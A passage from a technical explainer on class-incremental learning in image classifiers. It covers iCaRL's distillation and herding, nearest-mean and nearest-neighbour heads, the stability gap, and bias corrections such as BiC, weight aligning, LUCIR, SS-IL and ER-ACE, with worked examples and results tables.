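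$$\ell = -\sum_{k \text{ new}} \big[ t_k \log g_k + (1 - t_k) \log (1 - g_k) \big] - \sum_{k \text{ old}} \big[ q_k \log g_k + (1 - q_k) \log (1 - g_k) \big]$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_k$ is the network's output for old class $k$ before the update. The first sum is the classification loss and the second is the distillation loss.

The derivative with respect to a logit is the current output minus its target. An old class's row therefore moves by $\eta (q_k - g_k) z$, which is zero at the start of training because the network still produces the saved outputs. The softmax loss pushed the cat and dog rows away from the fox features on the first step, whereas iCaRL's loss would move those rows only after changes to the body or the head had altered their outputs, and would then push the outputs back towards the saved values.

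The formula has a drawback for stored images. If the network's cat output for a stored cat image was only 0.7 before the update, training pushes the cat row's output for that image towards 0.7 rather than 1. The image's true label affects only the new classes' outputs, which have a target of 0.

### Herding on five points

Herding picks images one at a time so that the average of those picked so far stays as close as possible to the class mean $\mu$. The $k$-th pick is

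$$p_k = \arg\min_x \Big\| \mu - \frac{1}{k} \Big( f(x) + \sum_{j<k} f(p_j) \Big) \Big\|$$

Take a class with five images, whose feature vectors are in the table below. Their mean is $(3, 3)$. Each cell gives the distance between that mean and the average of the stored set if the candidate joins it. (iCaRL also scales all vectors to length 1, which the example leaves out.)

| Image | Features | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
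|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | **1.00** | | |
| B | (4, 4) | 1.41 | 1.12 | **0.47** |
| C | (5, 5) | 2.83 | 1.80 | 0.67 |
| D | (2, 0) | 3.16 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| E | (0, 3) | 3.00 | **1.00** | |

A is closest to the mean, so it comes first. E comes second, even though it is one of the farthest points, because it lies on the opposite side of the mean from A and balances it. B comes third. The average of the three is $(2.67, 3.33)$, which is 0.47 from the mean. Three images picked at random would be 0.93 away on average.

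The order matters when the memory shrinks. If the class can later keep only two images, iCaRL drops B, and the average of A and E is still 1.00 from the mean. By then the learner has deleted the other images, so it could not work out a better pair.

*A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) uses "herding" for a simpler procedure, which ranks images by distance to the class mean and keeps the closest. In the example, this would select A, B and C, which all lie on the same side of the mean. Their average is 1.67 from the mean, worse than a typical random choice. Results for "herding" in different papers may therefore come from different procedures.

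### Why the means follow the features

When the two features of cats and dogs swap, iCaRL passes the stored images through the same changed body as the test images. The stored cat images now have features near $(0, 2)$, so the cat mean moves there too, and accuracy stays at 100% without any training. This works only because iCaRL stores images, since stored feature vectors would be as outdated as the head's old rows.

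The rule is itself a linear head. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\| z - \mu_k \|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2 \, \mu_k \cdot z + \| \mu_k \|^2$$

Since $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, the closest mean is the one with the largest $\mu_k \cdot z - \|\mu_k\|^2 / 2$, which is a logit with weight row $\mu_k$ and bias $-\|\mu_k\|^2 / 2$. iCaRL scales feature vectors and means to length 1, so the bias is the same for every class and can be dropped, leaving the logit $\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $z$ and $\mu_k$. Differences in row length or bias therefore can't favor any class.

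Class means therefore cannot beat the best linear head on the same features. They can do worse because each mean depends only on its own class's images, not on where similar classes lie. They outperform a trained head when that head is far from the best one.

A class mean stays up to date with the features only if the learner recomputes it. *STABLE* uses a head built on class means but keeps no old images, so it computes each class's mean only while that class's data are available. When an ordinary optimiser was used to train small add-on weights in a pretrained image model, this head's accuracy after 50 tasks of CIFAR-100 was 1.3%. It was 88.8% with an optimiser that limited how far the weights could move from one task to the next.

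### What the means add to accuracy

Rebuffi and colleagues tested the rule by training one network with iCaRL and classifying the same test images in several ways. The figures below are average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is the accuracy on all classes seen so far, measured after each step and averaged over the steps.

| Classes per step | Updates after the first step | Means of stored images | Network's own outputs | Means of all training data |
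|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 57.0% | 36.6% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 19 | 61.2% | 50.9% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 64.1% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 67.2% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Classifying with class means scores 0.4 points higher than using the network's own outputs with one update, and 20.4 points higher with 49. Each update leaves the head's rows for old classes slightly wrong, and the next update saves the outputs of those rows as its targets, so the errors can accumulate. The means are recomputed from the stored images each time, so the head's errors don't carry over to them.

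The last column shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping only a few images, which is 0.4 points with ten classes per step and 2.3 points with two. Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the memory size and found that the means of stored images did about as well as the true means once the memory held at least 1,000 images. The head's outputs were less accurate at every memory size.

The confusion matrices fit this account. iCaRL's errors were spread evenly over old and new classes. A network trained with the same distillation but without stored images was biased towards recent classes, and one with plain training predicted only classes from the last step. Freezing the body after the first step biased predictions towards the first classes.

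Rebuffi and colleagues also trained networks on the new and stored images without distillation, and the results complicate this explanation. With two classes per step, these networks reached 57.0% with their own outputs and 57.6% with class means. The 20-point gap therefore nearly disappears without distillation, and the full iCaRL method did no better in this setting than an ordinary head trained with replay. Without distillation, the gain from class means also increases with the number of classes per step, from 0.6 points with two classes to 3.8 points with 50, which is the opposite of the trend with distillation.

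The class counts may explain this. With two classes per step, each update trains on 1,000 new images and 2,000 stored ones, so the new classes don't dominate. With 50 classes per step, there are 25,000 new images against the same 2,000, and a plainly trained head becomes biased towards the new classes. Class means seem to correct both this imbalance, which is worst in large steps, and the error that distillation passes from one update to the next, which is worst in many small ones.

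### Is the rule better, or was the head just badly trained?

Javed and Shafait (2018) reimplemented iCaRL in *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* and concluded that its success came from distillation on the stored images, not from herding or the mean rule. They argued that the trained head did badly only because training gave it a removable bias.

They attribute the bias to the distillation targets, which come from the old network's outputs on new images and can give some old classes almost no probability. Suppose the old network was trained on dogs, cats and whales, and gives a photo of a fox logits of 6, 3 and 0 for those classes. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. Training on thousands of such photos makes the new network assign a very low whale probability to almost any image.

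Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 before the softmax makes the targets more even. With $T = 3$ the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the whale class still has a noticeable share. Javed and Shafait used softmax outputs at $T = 3$ and trained with two classes per step, where Rebuffi and colleagues had found the largest gap. The trained head reached 58.2% and the class means 57.8%. In a second test they left the temperature at 1 and divided each class's output by that class's total share of the training targets. With only 500 stored images, the trained head again did about as well as the means.

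Together with the ablation above, this is good evidence that the 20-point gap came mostly from the original loss. But changing the loss doesn't always close the gap. *Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 with softened distillation ($T = 2$). After the last task, class means reached 44.0% accuracy and the trained head 33.5%. The head had no biases and scaled its rows and features to length 1, so this gap must have come from rows pointing in poor directions, not from long rows or large biases.

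Łapacz and colleagues found that, on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, replacing the trained head with class means raised the accuracy of Learning without Forgetting from 21.6% to 31.0%. For SS-IL, Ahn and colleagues' method with separate softmaxes for old and new classes, the trained head scored 31.8% and the means 31.1%, so the means didn't help when training had already dealt with recency bias. But when Łapacz and colleagues trained with ordinary replay and told the model which task each test image came from, the means beat the head's rows for that task. Recency bias can't affect that comparison, so the mismatch between old rows and changed features must cause this part of the means' advantage.

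Javed and Shafait seem to be right that the mean rule is not inherently a better classifier, and a trained head with the right correction can match or beat it. Wu and colleagues, whose logit correction the next section covers, reported higher accuracy than iCaRL. The practical advantage of the mean rule is that it corrects both the bias and the mismatch without extra training or settings to tune.

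They also found no difference between herding and random selection. They attribute this to the next update changing the features, after which images chosen to match the class mean may no longer match it. Other studies found a benefit, though usually a small one. Masana and colleagues report that almost all the methods they tested did best with herding, with random selection usually close behind. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) also found that herding helps most methods, by varying amounts.

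Subedi's method addresses the drift by repeating the herding for every class after each task, choosing from a pool of up to 6,000 images, three times the number used for replay. Herding then scored 44.0% and random selection 41.6%, but the difference is uncertain because it rests on three training runs. The method also beat iCaRL, which scored 42.3% in the same study. However, Subedi's method stored more images and used a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repeating the herding. Herding takes little compute, so even a gain of a point or two may justify it, but the choice of loss or classifier matters more.

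### The stability gap

All the accuracies so far come from tests at the end of a task. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) instead tested models after every update, and found that accuracy on old classes collapses at the start of each new task and then partly recovers. The paper calls this the stability gap. It occurs even in methods that look stable at the end of each task, and matters for any system that has to make predictions while it trains.

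Łapacz and colleagues measure the stability gap as the largest drop in an old task's accuracy while the model learns a new task, divided by the accuracy before that training began. If accuracy starts at 60%, falls to 15% and recovers to 40%, the gap is 45/60, or 75%, but testing only at the end would show a loss of 20 points. They tested after each epoch, so they may have missed deeper drops between tests.

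To separate the head's effect from the body's, they trained with replay on ten tasks per data set, using a memory of 2,000 randomly chosen images. They compared the linear head with nearest-mean classification, computing the class means from either the stored images or all the old training data.

| | Linear head | Means of stored images | Means of all old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, final accuracy | 21.0% | 31.1% | 36.1% |
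| CIFAR-100, stability gap | 63.0% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet-100, final accuracy | 32.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet-100, stability gap | 49.2% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

The body is the same in all three columns, so the head accounts for most of the collapse. On CIFAR-100, the mean rule reduces the drop from 63% to 23%. The body accounts for at most the remaining 23%, since the mean rule may add errors of its own.

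The gradient formula suggests how the head could collapse and recover. In the first steps, the new rows grow quickly and the old rows move away from the new features. This soon raises the loss on the stored images, so their gradients grow and pull the old rows part of the way back. Łapacz and colleagues tried training the new rows alone for a few epochs before the body started to change, but it made no difference, so poorly initialised new rows are probably not the main cause of the collapse.

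The linear head still had a stability gap when all the old data were kept in training, so imbalance does not fully explain the gap either. Classifying by class means was slightly more stable, but its average accuracy was similar to the linear head's, which again suggests that class means help most when the training data are unbalanced.

The results also held when the body started from pretrained weights. Class means raised final accuracy from 44.6% to 54.3% on ten tasks of aircraft photographs, but added only about 2 points on ten tasks of bird species. Lowering the body's learning rate helped both classification rules, and the means remained more accurate.

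On CIFAR-100, Łapacz and colleagues found that class means computed from all old data gave 5 points higher accuracy than means computed from stored images, a much larger gap than the 0.4 points that Rebuffi and colleagues measured. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because theirs is final accuracy and Rebuffi and colleagues' is an average over all steps. Łapacz and colleagues also chose the stored images at random and used no distillation. The gap may also be larger because the network trains on the stored images repeatedly and fits them much better than the rest of their class, which could make their features unrepresentative and their average inaccurate.

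Class means still outperform a trained head when the memory is small. *Supervised Contrastive Replay* (2021) compared the two in five replay methods that see each example only once. Class means improved all five, generally by more when the memory was smaller. On CIFAR-100, one method reached 22% accuracy with class means and 1,000 stored images, but needed 5,000 images to match that with its softmax head. The gain was less clear for a method that chooses which images to store by how much their gradients differ. This method sometimes stored few or no images of a class, and a class mean can't be computed without any.

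### Means built only after training

The methods above use the stored images both for replay during training and for computing the class means afterwards. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues used them only for the means. They trained on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, without replay or any other protection against forgetting, and then classified with class means computed from five random images per class.

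They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes them away from the features of other images in the batch. This loss doesn't need a classifier head, so there are no class weights to go out of date during training.

| Method | Images in memory per class | First task, at the end | All tasks, at the end |
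|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training with cross-entropy | 0 | 20.8% | 35.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0 | 36.2% | 47.7% |
| Contrastive loss, then class means | 5 | 48.0% | 53.9% |
| Replay | 5 | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Replay | 20 | 61.3% | 65.2% |

With the same five images per class, computing the class means after training comes within a point of replay on average, and replay takes about twice the compute. Because the network never trains on the stored images, their features shouldn't suffer from the overfitting described above. The method also works without stored images, as long as a few examples of the old classes become available later.

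Like their probe results, these results are for the task-incremental setting, so they don't show whether the means would separate classes from different tasks, which the contrastive loss never pushed apart. The experiment also changed the loss and the classifier together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. With 20 images per class, replay was more than 11 points better, since replay protects the body and computing the means at the end can't.

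### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour head keeps individual examples instead of averaging them. It finds the $k$ stored examples whose features are closest to the input's and predicts the most common class among them. Like the mean rule, it has no weight rows for gradients to change. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021), an earlier version of Lesort and colleagues' study of the last layer, notes that both kinds of head need stored examples whenever the features drift.

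Rebuffi and colleagues ruled out nearest-neighbour classification because storing all the training data breaks their requirement of bounded memory. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) drops that requirement on the grounds that storage is cheap compared with computation. Its method stores every example, adapts after each one, and searches for approximate neighbours so that prediction stays fast on large data sets. Storing only the features takes little space. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, 512 four-byte numbers per image take about 100 megabytes.

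The harder problem is drift, because each change to the body makes every stored feature vector outdated. One solution is to keep the body fixed. Nakata, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*, used a pretrained body and added new knowledge only by adding images, labels and features to a database. Their system reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet without further training of the network, and 90.8% on CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting. The stored features don't go out of date, but they also can't improve on new kinds of images.

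Another solution is to keep a small memory of examples and encode them again after each update. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Incremental Continual Learning with Adaptive Classification Criterion* (2023) does this for a language model. To classify an input from an earlier task, it encodes that task's stored examples with the current model, takes the nearest ones by cosine similarity, and turns the similarities into a probability for each label.

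### Classes that need more than one mean

A single mean describes a class well if its feature vectors form one compact group. Suppose instead that dogs form two equal groups, one near $(2, 0)$ and one near $(0, 2)$, and cats lie near $(1, 1)$. The mean of the dogs is also near $(1, 1)$, so the nearest-mean rule cannot reliably separate the two classes.

No other linear head can solve this case either. The difference between the dog logit and the cat logit changes linearly across the feature space, so its value at $(1, 1)$ is the average of its values at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. If the dog logit is higher than the cat logit for both groups of dogs, it is also higher for the cats. A linear probe's poor accuracy would therefore suggest a fault in the body, although the three groups are perfectly separate. A nearest-neighbour head, or a rule with two means for dogs, classifies all of them correctly.

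Broad classes are the most likely to split like this. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) tested this on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. When each class was a whole alphabet, using several means per class was significantly more accurate than using one. When each class was a single character, one mean per class was enough. *Continual Learning for Autonomous Robots* (2024) reports that the classes a robot meets in natural settings often don't form a single group, and its method adds means to a class as unfamiliar examples appear. *Steering Prototypes with Prompt-tuning for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (2023) also uses several means per class, on the grounds that using one assumes the features spread evenly around a single centre.

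*FeNeC* (Książek, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2025) tests how using several means per class instead of one affects accuracy. It freezes the body, divides each class's feature vectors into clusters, and classifies by a vote among the nearest cluster centres. The baseline uses one mean per class and the same kind of distance, which accounts for how the class spreads in each direction. The table gives accuracy after the last task.

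| Data set and body | One mean per class | Several means per class | Clusters chosen by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 85.7% | 87.2% | 26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 62.0% | 63.3% | 47 |
| ImageNet-Subset, ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 72.5% | 43 |
| ImageNet-R, pretrained transformer | 64.0% | 64.1% | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.6% | 52.9% | 1 |

Even these gains came partly from other tuned settings rather than the clusters. When Książek and colleagues kept those settings but used a single cluster, accuracy was only 0.4 to 0.8 points lower on the first three data sets. The distance measure mattered more. Replacing plain distance with one that accounts for each class's spread raised average incremental accuracy on ImageNet-R from 63.3% to 70.4%.

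The number of images per class probably limits the method. Most classes in ImageNet-Subset have 1,300 training images, while many in ImageNet-R have fewer than 100, and tuning on ImageNet-R led to a single cluster. The count can't be the only factor, because tuning also led to a single cluster on Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 images per class. With 20 stored images per class, a learner would have to estimate each of five means from about four images, so one mean is the safer default.

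## Correcting a head that favours recent classes

A nearest-mean classifier has to pass every stored image through the body again each time the features change. When Caccia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in a single pass and tested the model after every ten batches, iCaRL took 294 trillion arithmetic operations, mostly to recompute its means, while replay with a trained head took 17 trillion. The trained head is therefore worth keeping if its recency bias can be removed with little computation. Masana and colleagues compared thirteen methods and found that those that explicitly address this bias do better than those that don't.

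### The size of the bias

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored images. After the last task they sorted the errors on 8,000 test images of old classes and 2,000 of new ones.

| Training loss | Old images labelled as a new class | Old images labelled as a wrong old class | New images mislabelled |
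|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 4,027 | 1,333 | 314 |
| Classification and distillation | 4,314 | 1,012 | 383 |

The model assigned about half of the images from old classes to the 20 newest classes. Distillation reduced the confusion among old classes but slightly increased the bias towards new ones, so overall accuracy didn't improve (43.3% without distillation, 42.9% with it). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the distillation loss, which compares only the outputs for old classes. It therefore penalizes confusing one old class with another, but not giving a new class a high logit.

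Distillation can also pass the bias on from one task to the next. Ahn and colleagues ran the images of each new task through the model from the previous task, which assigned most of them to the classes it had learned last. Those skewed outputs are the targets for the next round of training. To keep preferences between tasks out of the targets, Ahn and colleagues compute the distillation softmax separately within each earlier task. On ImageNet in ten tasks with 20,000 stored images, this raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 56.8% without any other correction.

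### Two parameters fitted on held-out images

In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu and colleagues use a method called BiC (bias correction) to correct the logits after training.

1. Set aside a tenth of the stored images, and the same number of images per class from the new data.
2. Train the body and the head on everything else, with classification and distillation losses.
3. Freeze both, and fit two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, on the images set aside.

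The corrected logits are

$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ \alpha \, o_k + \beta & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class} \end{cases}$$

and step 3 minimises the ordinary cross-entropy of $q$. In the last of five tasks on CIFAR-100, each old class has 25 stored images, so only two or three per class are available for the fit. That is enough because all the new classes share the same two numbers.

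The images used to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have to be held out because the network overfits the stored images it trains on. Suppose the head labels all 25 stored cats correctly but only four in ten unseen cats. A fit on the stored cats would find almost no bias and give $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 0$. Held-out images have features more like those of test images, so a fit on them can detect the bias.

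Held-out images can't be used to train the body, so final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell as more were held out, from 56.7% with a tenth of the stored images held out to 54.3% with a fifth and 51.2% with two fifths.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the damage was in the head. They froze the body after the last task and retrained the head on all the training data, including old images that a continual learner would have deleted.

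| CIFAR-100 after five tasks | Accuracy on all 100 classes |
|---|---|
| Trained head, uncorrected | 40.3% |
| BiC | 56.7% |
| Last layer retrained on all data | 60.9% |

Retraining the last layer added 20.6 points, and BiC recovered 16.4 of them without any of the deleted data. Most of the head's error was therefore a general preference for new classes over old ones. A gap to full retraining remained, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the body. Zhao and colleagues reached 70.1% by training a network of the same depth on all 100 classes at once, which suggests the body accounted for about 9 points.

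BiC's advantage over iCaRL was larger on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were about equal. After ten tasks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, BiC reached 73.2% and iCaRL 44.0% in top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if its true class is among the five highest scores. On 10,000 people's faces, the figures were 88.0% and 65.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more similar classes from different tasks, and a small bias is enough to change which of two similar classes the model picks.

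If $\alpha$ is positive, BiC preserves the order of scores within the old classes and within the new classes, so the corrected head always picks either the original head's best old class or its best new class. If cat and dog are both old classes or both new ones, a cat that the original head scores higher as a dog will never be classified as a cat, however well BiC's two parameters are fitted.

IL2M, described by Masana and colleagues, corrects each old class separately and needs no training. When the network first learns a class, IL2M records the average probability that the network gives that class on images of it. Suppose this average was 0.9 for cats and has since fallen to 0.3, while the average for newly learned classes has stayed at 0.9. IL2M then multiplies the cat probability by 3 whenever the network's top choice is a new class. A cat photo with probabilities of 0.25 for cat and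 0.60 for fox, a new class, would get 0.75 for cat and be classified correctly. But IL2M estimates the current average from stored images that the network has trained on, so it probably underestimates how far the average has fallen. On ImageNet in ten tasks with 10,000 stored images, Ahn and colleagues measured average accuracies of 45.8% for uncorrected replay, 48.4% for IL2M and 56.4% for BiC, though BiC also benefits from distillation.

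### Rescaling the new rows

Weight aligning, the method of Zhao and colleagues, computes its correction from the head's own weights. They found that the head's rows had roughly equal lengths after the first task, when all classes had equal amounts of data, but after every later task the rows for the newest classes were much longer than the rest. They concluded that an unbiased head should have old and new rows of the same average length.

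Multiplying every new row by a number $\gamma$ multiplies the average length of the new rows by $\gamma$ too. For this to equal the average length of the old rows, $\gamma$ must be

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean of } \|w_k\| \text{ over old classes}}{\text{mean of } \|w_k\| \text{ over new classes}}$$

Their head has no bias terms, so the correction simply multiplies every new class's logit by $\gamma$.

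Suppose the head's rows for old classes have an average length of 1.0 and those for new classes 1.6, so that $\gamma = 1.0/1.6 = 0.625$. A photo of a cat, an old class, gets a logit of 3.0 for cat and 4.0 for fox, a new class, so the head misclassifies it as a fox. The correction reduces the fox logit to $0.625 \times 4.0 = 2.5$, and the head then predicts cat. A clear photo of a fox, with logits of 6.0 for fox and 3.0 for cat, is still classified as a fox because its corrected fox logit is 3.75.

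In the five-task experiment on CIFAR-100, weight aligning raised final accuracy from 42.9% to 59.2% with distillation, and from 43.3% to 50.8% without it. Distillation added nothing before the rows were aligned, but about 8 points afterwards. This fits the error counts above, since distillation had improved the choice among old classes and the bias had hidden the improvement.

Forcing all rows to have length 1 throughout training reached only 46.0%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the constraint pushes the bias into the body, where it is harder to correct. Scaling each row to length 1 after training also did worse than using a single shared factor, perhaps because it erases useful differences within each group.

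A row's length can also be a poor guide to the size of its logits. If the body ends in a ReLU, no feature is negative, so the row $(1, -3)$ never gives a larger logit than the row $(1, 0)$, even though it is about three times as long. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the head's weights positive during training, which improved accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

Unlike BiC, weight aligning leaves every stored image available for training. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes it reached 81.1% top-5 accuracy after ten tasks, against 73.2% for BiC, but on 100 classes the two scored about the same (84.1% and 84.4%). Zhao and colleagues took the BiC figures from the BiC paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap on 1,000 classes.

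### Uneven numbers of new classes

Most benchmarks add the same number of classes in every task. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning*, let the number vary from 1 to 15, as it might when a system learns new categories as they appear. This makes $\gamma$ unreliable for tasks that add few classes, because its denominator is the average length of the new rows. If the lengths of new rows have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $C$ of them has variance of about $\sigma^2/C$. With a single new class, one unusually long row would set the correction for the whole task.

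Their solution is to apply only part of the correction when few classes arrive:

$$\gamma' = (1 - \eta) + \eta \, \gamma, \qquad \eta = 1 - (1 - \eta_{\min}) \, e^{-(C-1)/\tau}$$

The constant $\eta_{\min}$ is the strength of the correction for a single new class, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the correction approaches full strength as the number of new classes grows. With the illustrative values $\eta_{\min} = 0.2$ and $\tau = 5$, and the earlier $\gamma$ of 0.625, one new class gives $\gamma' = 0.93$ and 15 new classes give $\gamma' = 0.64$. The weaker correction also has a drawback, because at $\gamma' = 0.93$ the fox logit in the example falls only to 3.7 and the cat stays misclassified.

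They also changed the loss, averaging it within each class and then over the classes in a batch, so that a class's influence doesn't depend on how many of its images the batch contains. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100, with the same class order and number of tasks throughout. DER here is a method that enlarges the network with each task and is unrelated to DER++. Both methods already included ordinary weight aligning.

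| | iCaRL | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 49.8% | 60.6% |
| Uneven tasks | 43.0% | 58.2% |
| Uneven tasks, loss averaged by class | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| Uneven tasks, loss averaged by class and partial aligning | 49.2% | 60.2% |

Partial aligning added about 4 points to iCaRL but only 0.2 to DER, which is well within the variation between runs. For DER, nearly all the recovery came from the loss.

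Uneven tasks also hurt methods whose classifiers have no rows to align, so the problem extends beyond row lengths. CL-LoRA, which adapts a pretrained body with small add-on weights, fell from 61.3% to 21.2% on car photographs.

### Corrections during training

Training can also prevent the bias from forming. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, replace the ordinary logit with a cosine, in a method known as LUCIR. They drop the biases and scale every row and every feature vector to length 1, so the logit is

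$$o_k = \eta \cos\theta_k$$

where $\eta$ is now a learned number that all classes share. Without it, the softmax could never become confident. With 100 classes, an image whose cosine is 1 with its own row and 0 with every other would get a probability of $e/(e + 99)$, or 2.7%. With $\eta = 10$, it would get 99.6%.

A cosine head removes any advantage from long rows or large biases, but new rows can still point in nearly the same direction as old ones. LUCIR therefore adds a loss that pushes each stored image's cosine with its own class's row to exceed its cosine with each of the two most similar new rows by at least 0.5.

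Hou and colleagues trained on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50, with 20 stored images per class. LUCIR scored 62.3% with its head and 60.2% with class means computed from its own features, while iCaRL scored 51.8% with its head and 59.1% with class means. LUCIR's result seems to conflict with the poor result Zhao and colleagues got from fixing row lengths during training, but LUCIR also constrains the features, as described below, so the two experiments differ in more than the head.

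Masking, which leaves some classes out of the softmax, is a second way to act during training. Caccia and colleagues' version, ER-ACE, uses two different losses:

$$L = L_{\text{stored images}}(\text{all classes}) + L_{\text{new images}}(\text{classes in the current batch})$$

The stored images still teach the head to separate old classes from new ones.

SS-IL uses separate softmaxes for old and new classes, so training never compares an old class with a new one. Adding 5 to every new class's logit would leave the probabilities within each softmax and the loss unchanged, but the head would label almost everything as new. The balance between the two groups therefore depends on how training happens to go. It came out well on ImageNet, where SS-IL averaged 65.2% and BiC 60.5% with 20,000 stored images. When Ahn and colleagues used the same distillation and training settings for both corrections,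 SS-IL's averaged 65.3% and BiC's 63.8%, so most of SS-IL's original lead came from something other than its separate softmaxes.

In the online setting, where the network receives each new image only once, Caccia and colleagues found that SS-IL learned the latest task poorly. They trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks with 20 stored images per class. Without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), final accuracy was 26.7% for ordinary replay, 35.1% for SS-IL and 42.6% for ER-ACE. With augmentation, ordinary replay rose to 40.3% and ER-ACE only to 43.4%. Augmentation and masking seem to fix some of the same problems, perhaps because both help most when the network overfits a few stored images.

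The corrections make different demands on the learner.

| Correction | What it needs | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| BiC | Held-out images of old and new classes, and a known end to each task | Scale and offset of the new logits |
| Weight aligning | Only the rows of the head, and a known end to each task | Average length of the new rows |
| Cosine head | Training with this head from the start | Unequal row lengths and biases |
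| SS-IL | Stored images, known task boundaries and the previous model | The push of new images on old rows |
| ER-ACE | Stored images | The same push, even when tasks have no clear boundaries |

ER-ACE does not need task boundaries, which matters when new classes mix gradually into the data. In such a test on CIFAR-10, again with 20 stored images per class, ER-ACE reached 44.5% accuracy and ordinary replay reached 32.1%, while SS-IL could not run.

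### Why rescaling can't undo a rotation

None of these corrections rotates an old row to follow features that have moved. Suppose continued training rotates all feature vectors by a quarter turn. Cats move from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ and dogs from $(0, 2)$ to $(-2, 0)$, while the rows stay at $(1, 0)$ for cat and $(0, 1)$ for dog.

A cat now has a cat logit of 0 and a dog logit of 2. A dog has a cat logit of −2 and a dog logit of 0. The head classifies every animal as a dog. Making the cat row longer doesn't help, because any multiple of 0 is still 0. A cosine head has the same problem, since the cat's cosine is 0 with the cat row and 1 with the dog row. BiC and weight aligning change only the logits of new classes, so they can't affect the choice between cats and dogs.

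The correct rows are now $(0, 1)$ for cat and $(-1, 0)$ for dog. They have the same length as before but point in different directions. Finding those directions requires old data or some knowledge of how the features moved.

Hou and colleagues try to prevent the rotation instead. They freeze the old rows and add a loss of $1 - \cos(z_{\text{old}}, z)$, where $z_{\text{old}}$ is the feature vector that the previous model gave the same image. They first considered a weaker loss that only preserves the cosines between the features and the old rows, but it would let features and rows rotate together without changing the old scores. Frozen rows can't rotate, so the features have to stay where they are.

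In the BiC experiment, head rows pointing in the wrong directions can't have lowered accuracy much. After the correction, BiC was only 4.2 points below a last layer retrained on all the data, and that gap also includes the effect of unequal row lengths within each group of classes. Distillation had probably kept the old rows roughly in line with the features. Without such protection, rotation could account for much more of the head's lost accuracy, and rescaling would recover less.

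### The corrections under a fixed compute budget

The experiments described so far all limit how many old images the learner can keep. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, limit computation instead, noting that a large benchmark costs a few cents a month to store but about $100 to train on once. Their learner can keep all the old data but gets a fixed number of training steps for each new portion.

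The experiments started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on the original 1,000 ImageNet classes and used three data streams, each split into 20 portions. Two streams added another 1,000 ImageNet classes, one class by class and the other in random order. The 2,000 classes together form ImageNet2K. The third stream contained 580,000 photographs from Google Landmarks, sorted by upload time. On ImageNet2K, each portion allowed 400 training steps of 1,500 images, which by the fifth portion covered only about 40% of the data seen so far.

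Prabhu and colleagues report in their summary that no method beat uniform sampling from memory. However, they compared the head corrections with class-balanced sampling using the ordinary loss, which had done slightly better than uniform sampling. They also list BiC, weight aligning and SS-IL in their overview of methods as unsuited to their set-up, since these apply only when new classes arrive in separate tasks. They still tested BiC and weight aligning on the class-by-class stream, but not SS-IL.

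| Correction | Streams tested | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine head | All three | Ahead at first on the shuffled ImageNet stream, but the baseline caught up |
| Modified ER-ACE loss | All three | The same |
| BiC | Class by class only | Somewhat competitive, but no better |
| Weight aligning | Class by class only | Clearly worse |
| Temperature scaling | Class by class only | No better |

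Two of these tests are weaker than they look. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, so it can't change the predicted class. Prabhu and colleagues also modified the ER-ACE loss, masking it for every image, old or new, because new images make up so little of a full memory that the original would have been almost the same as the ordinary loss.

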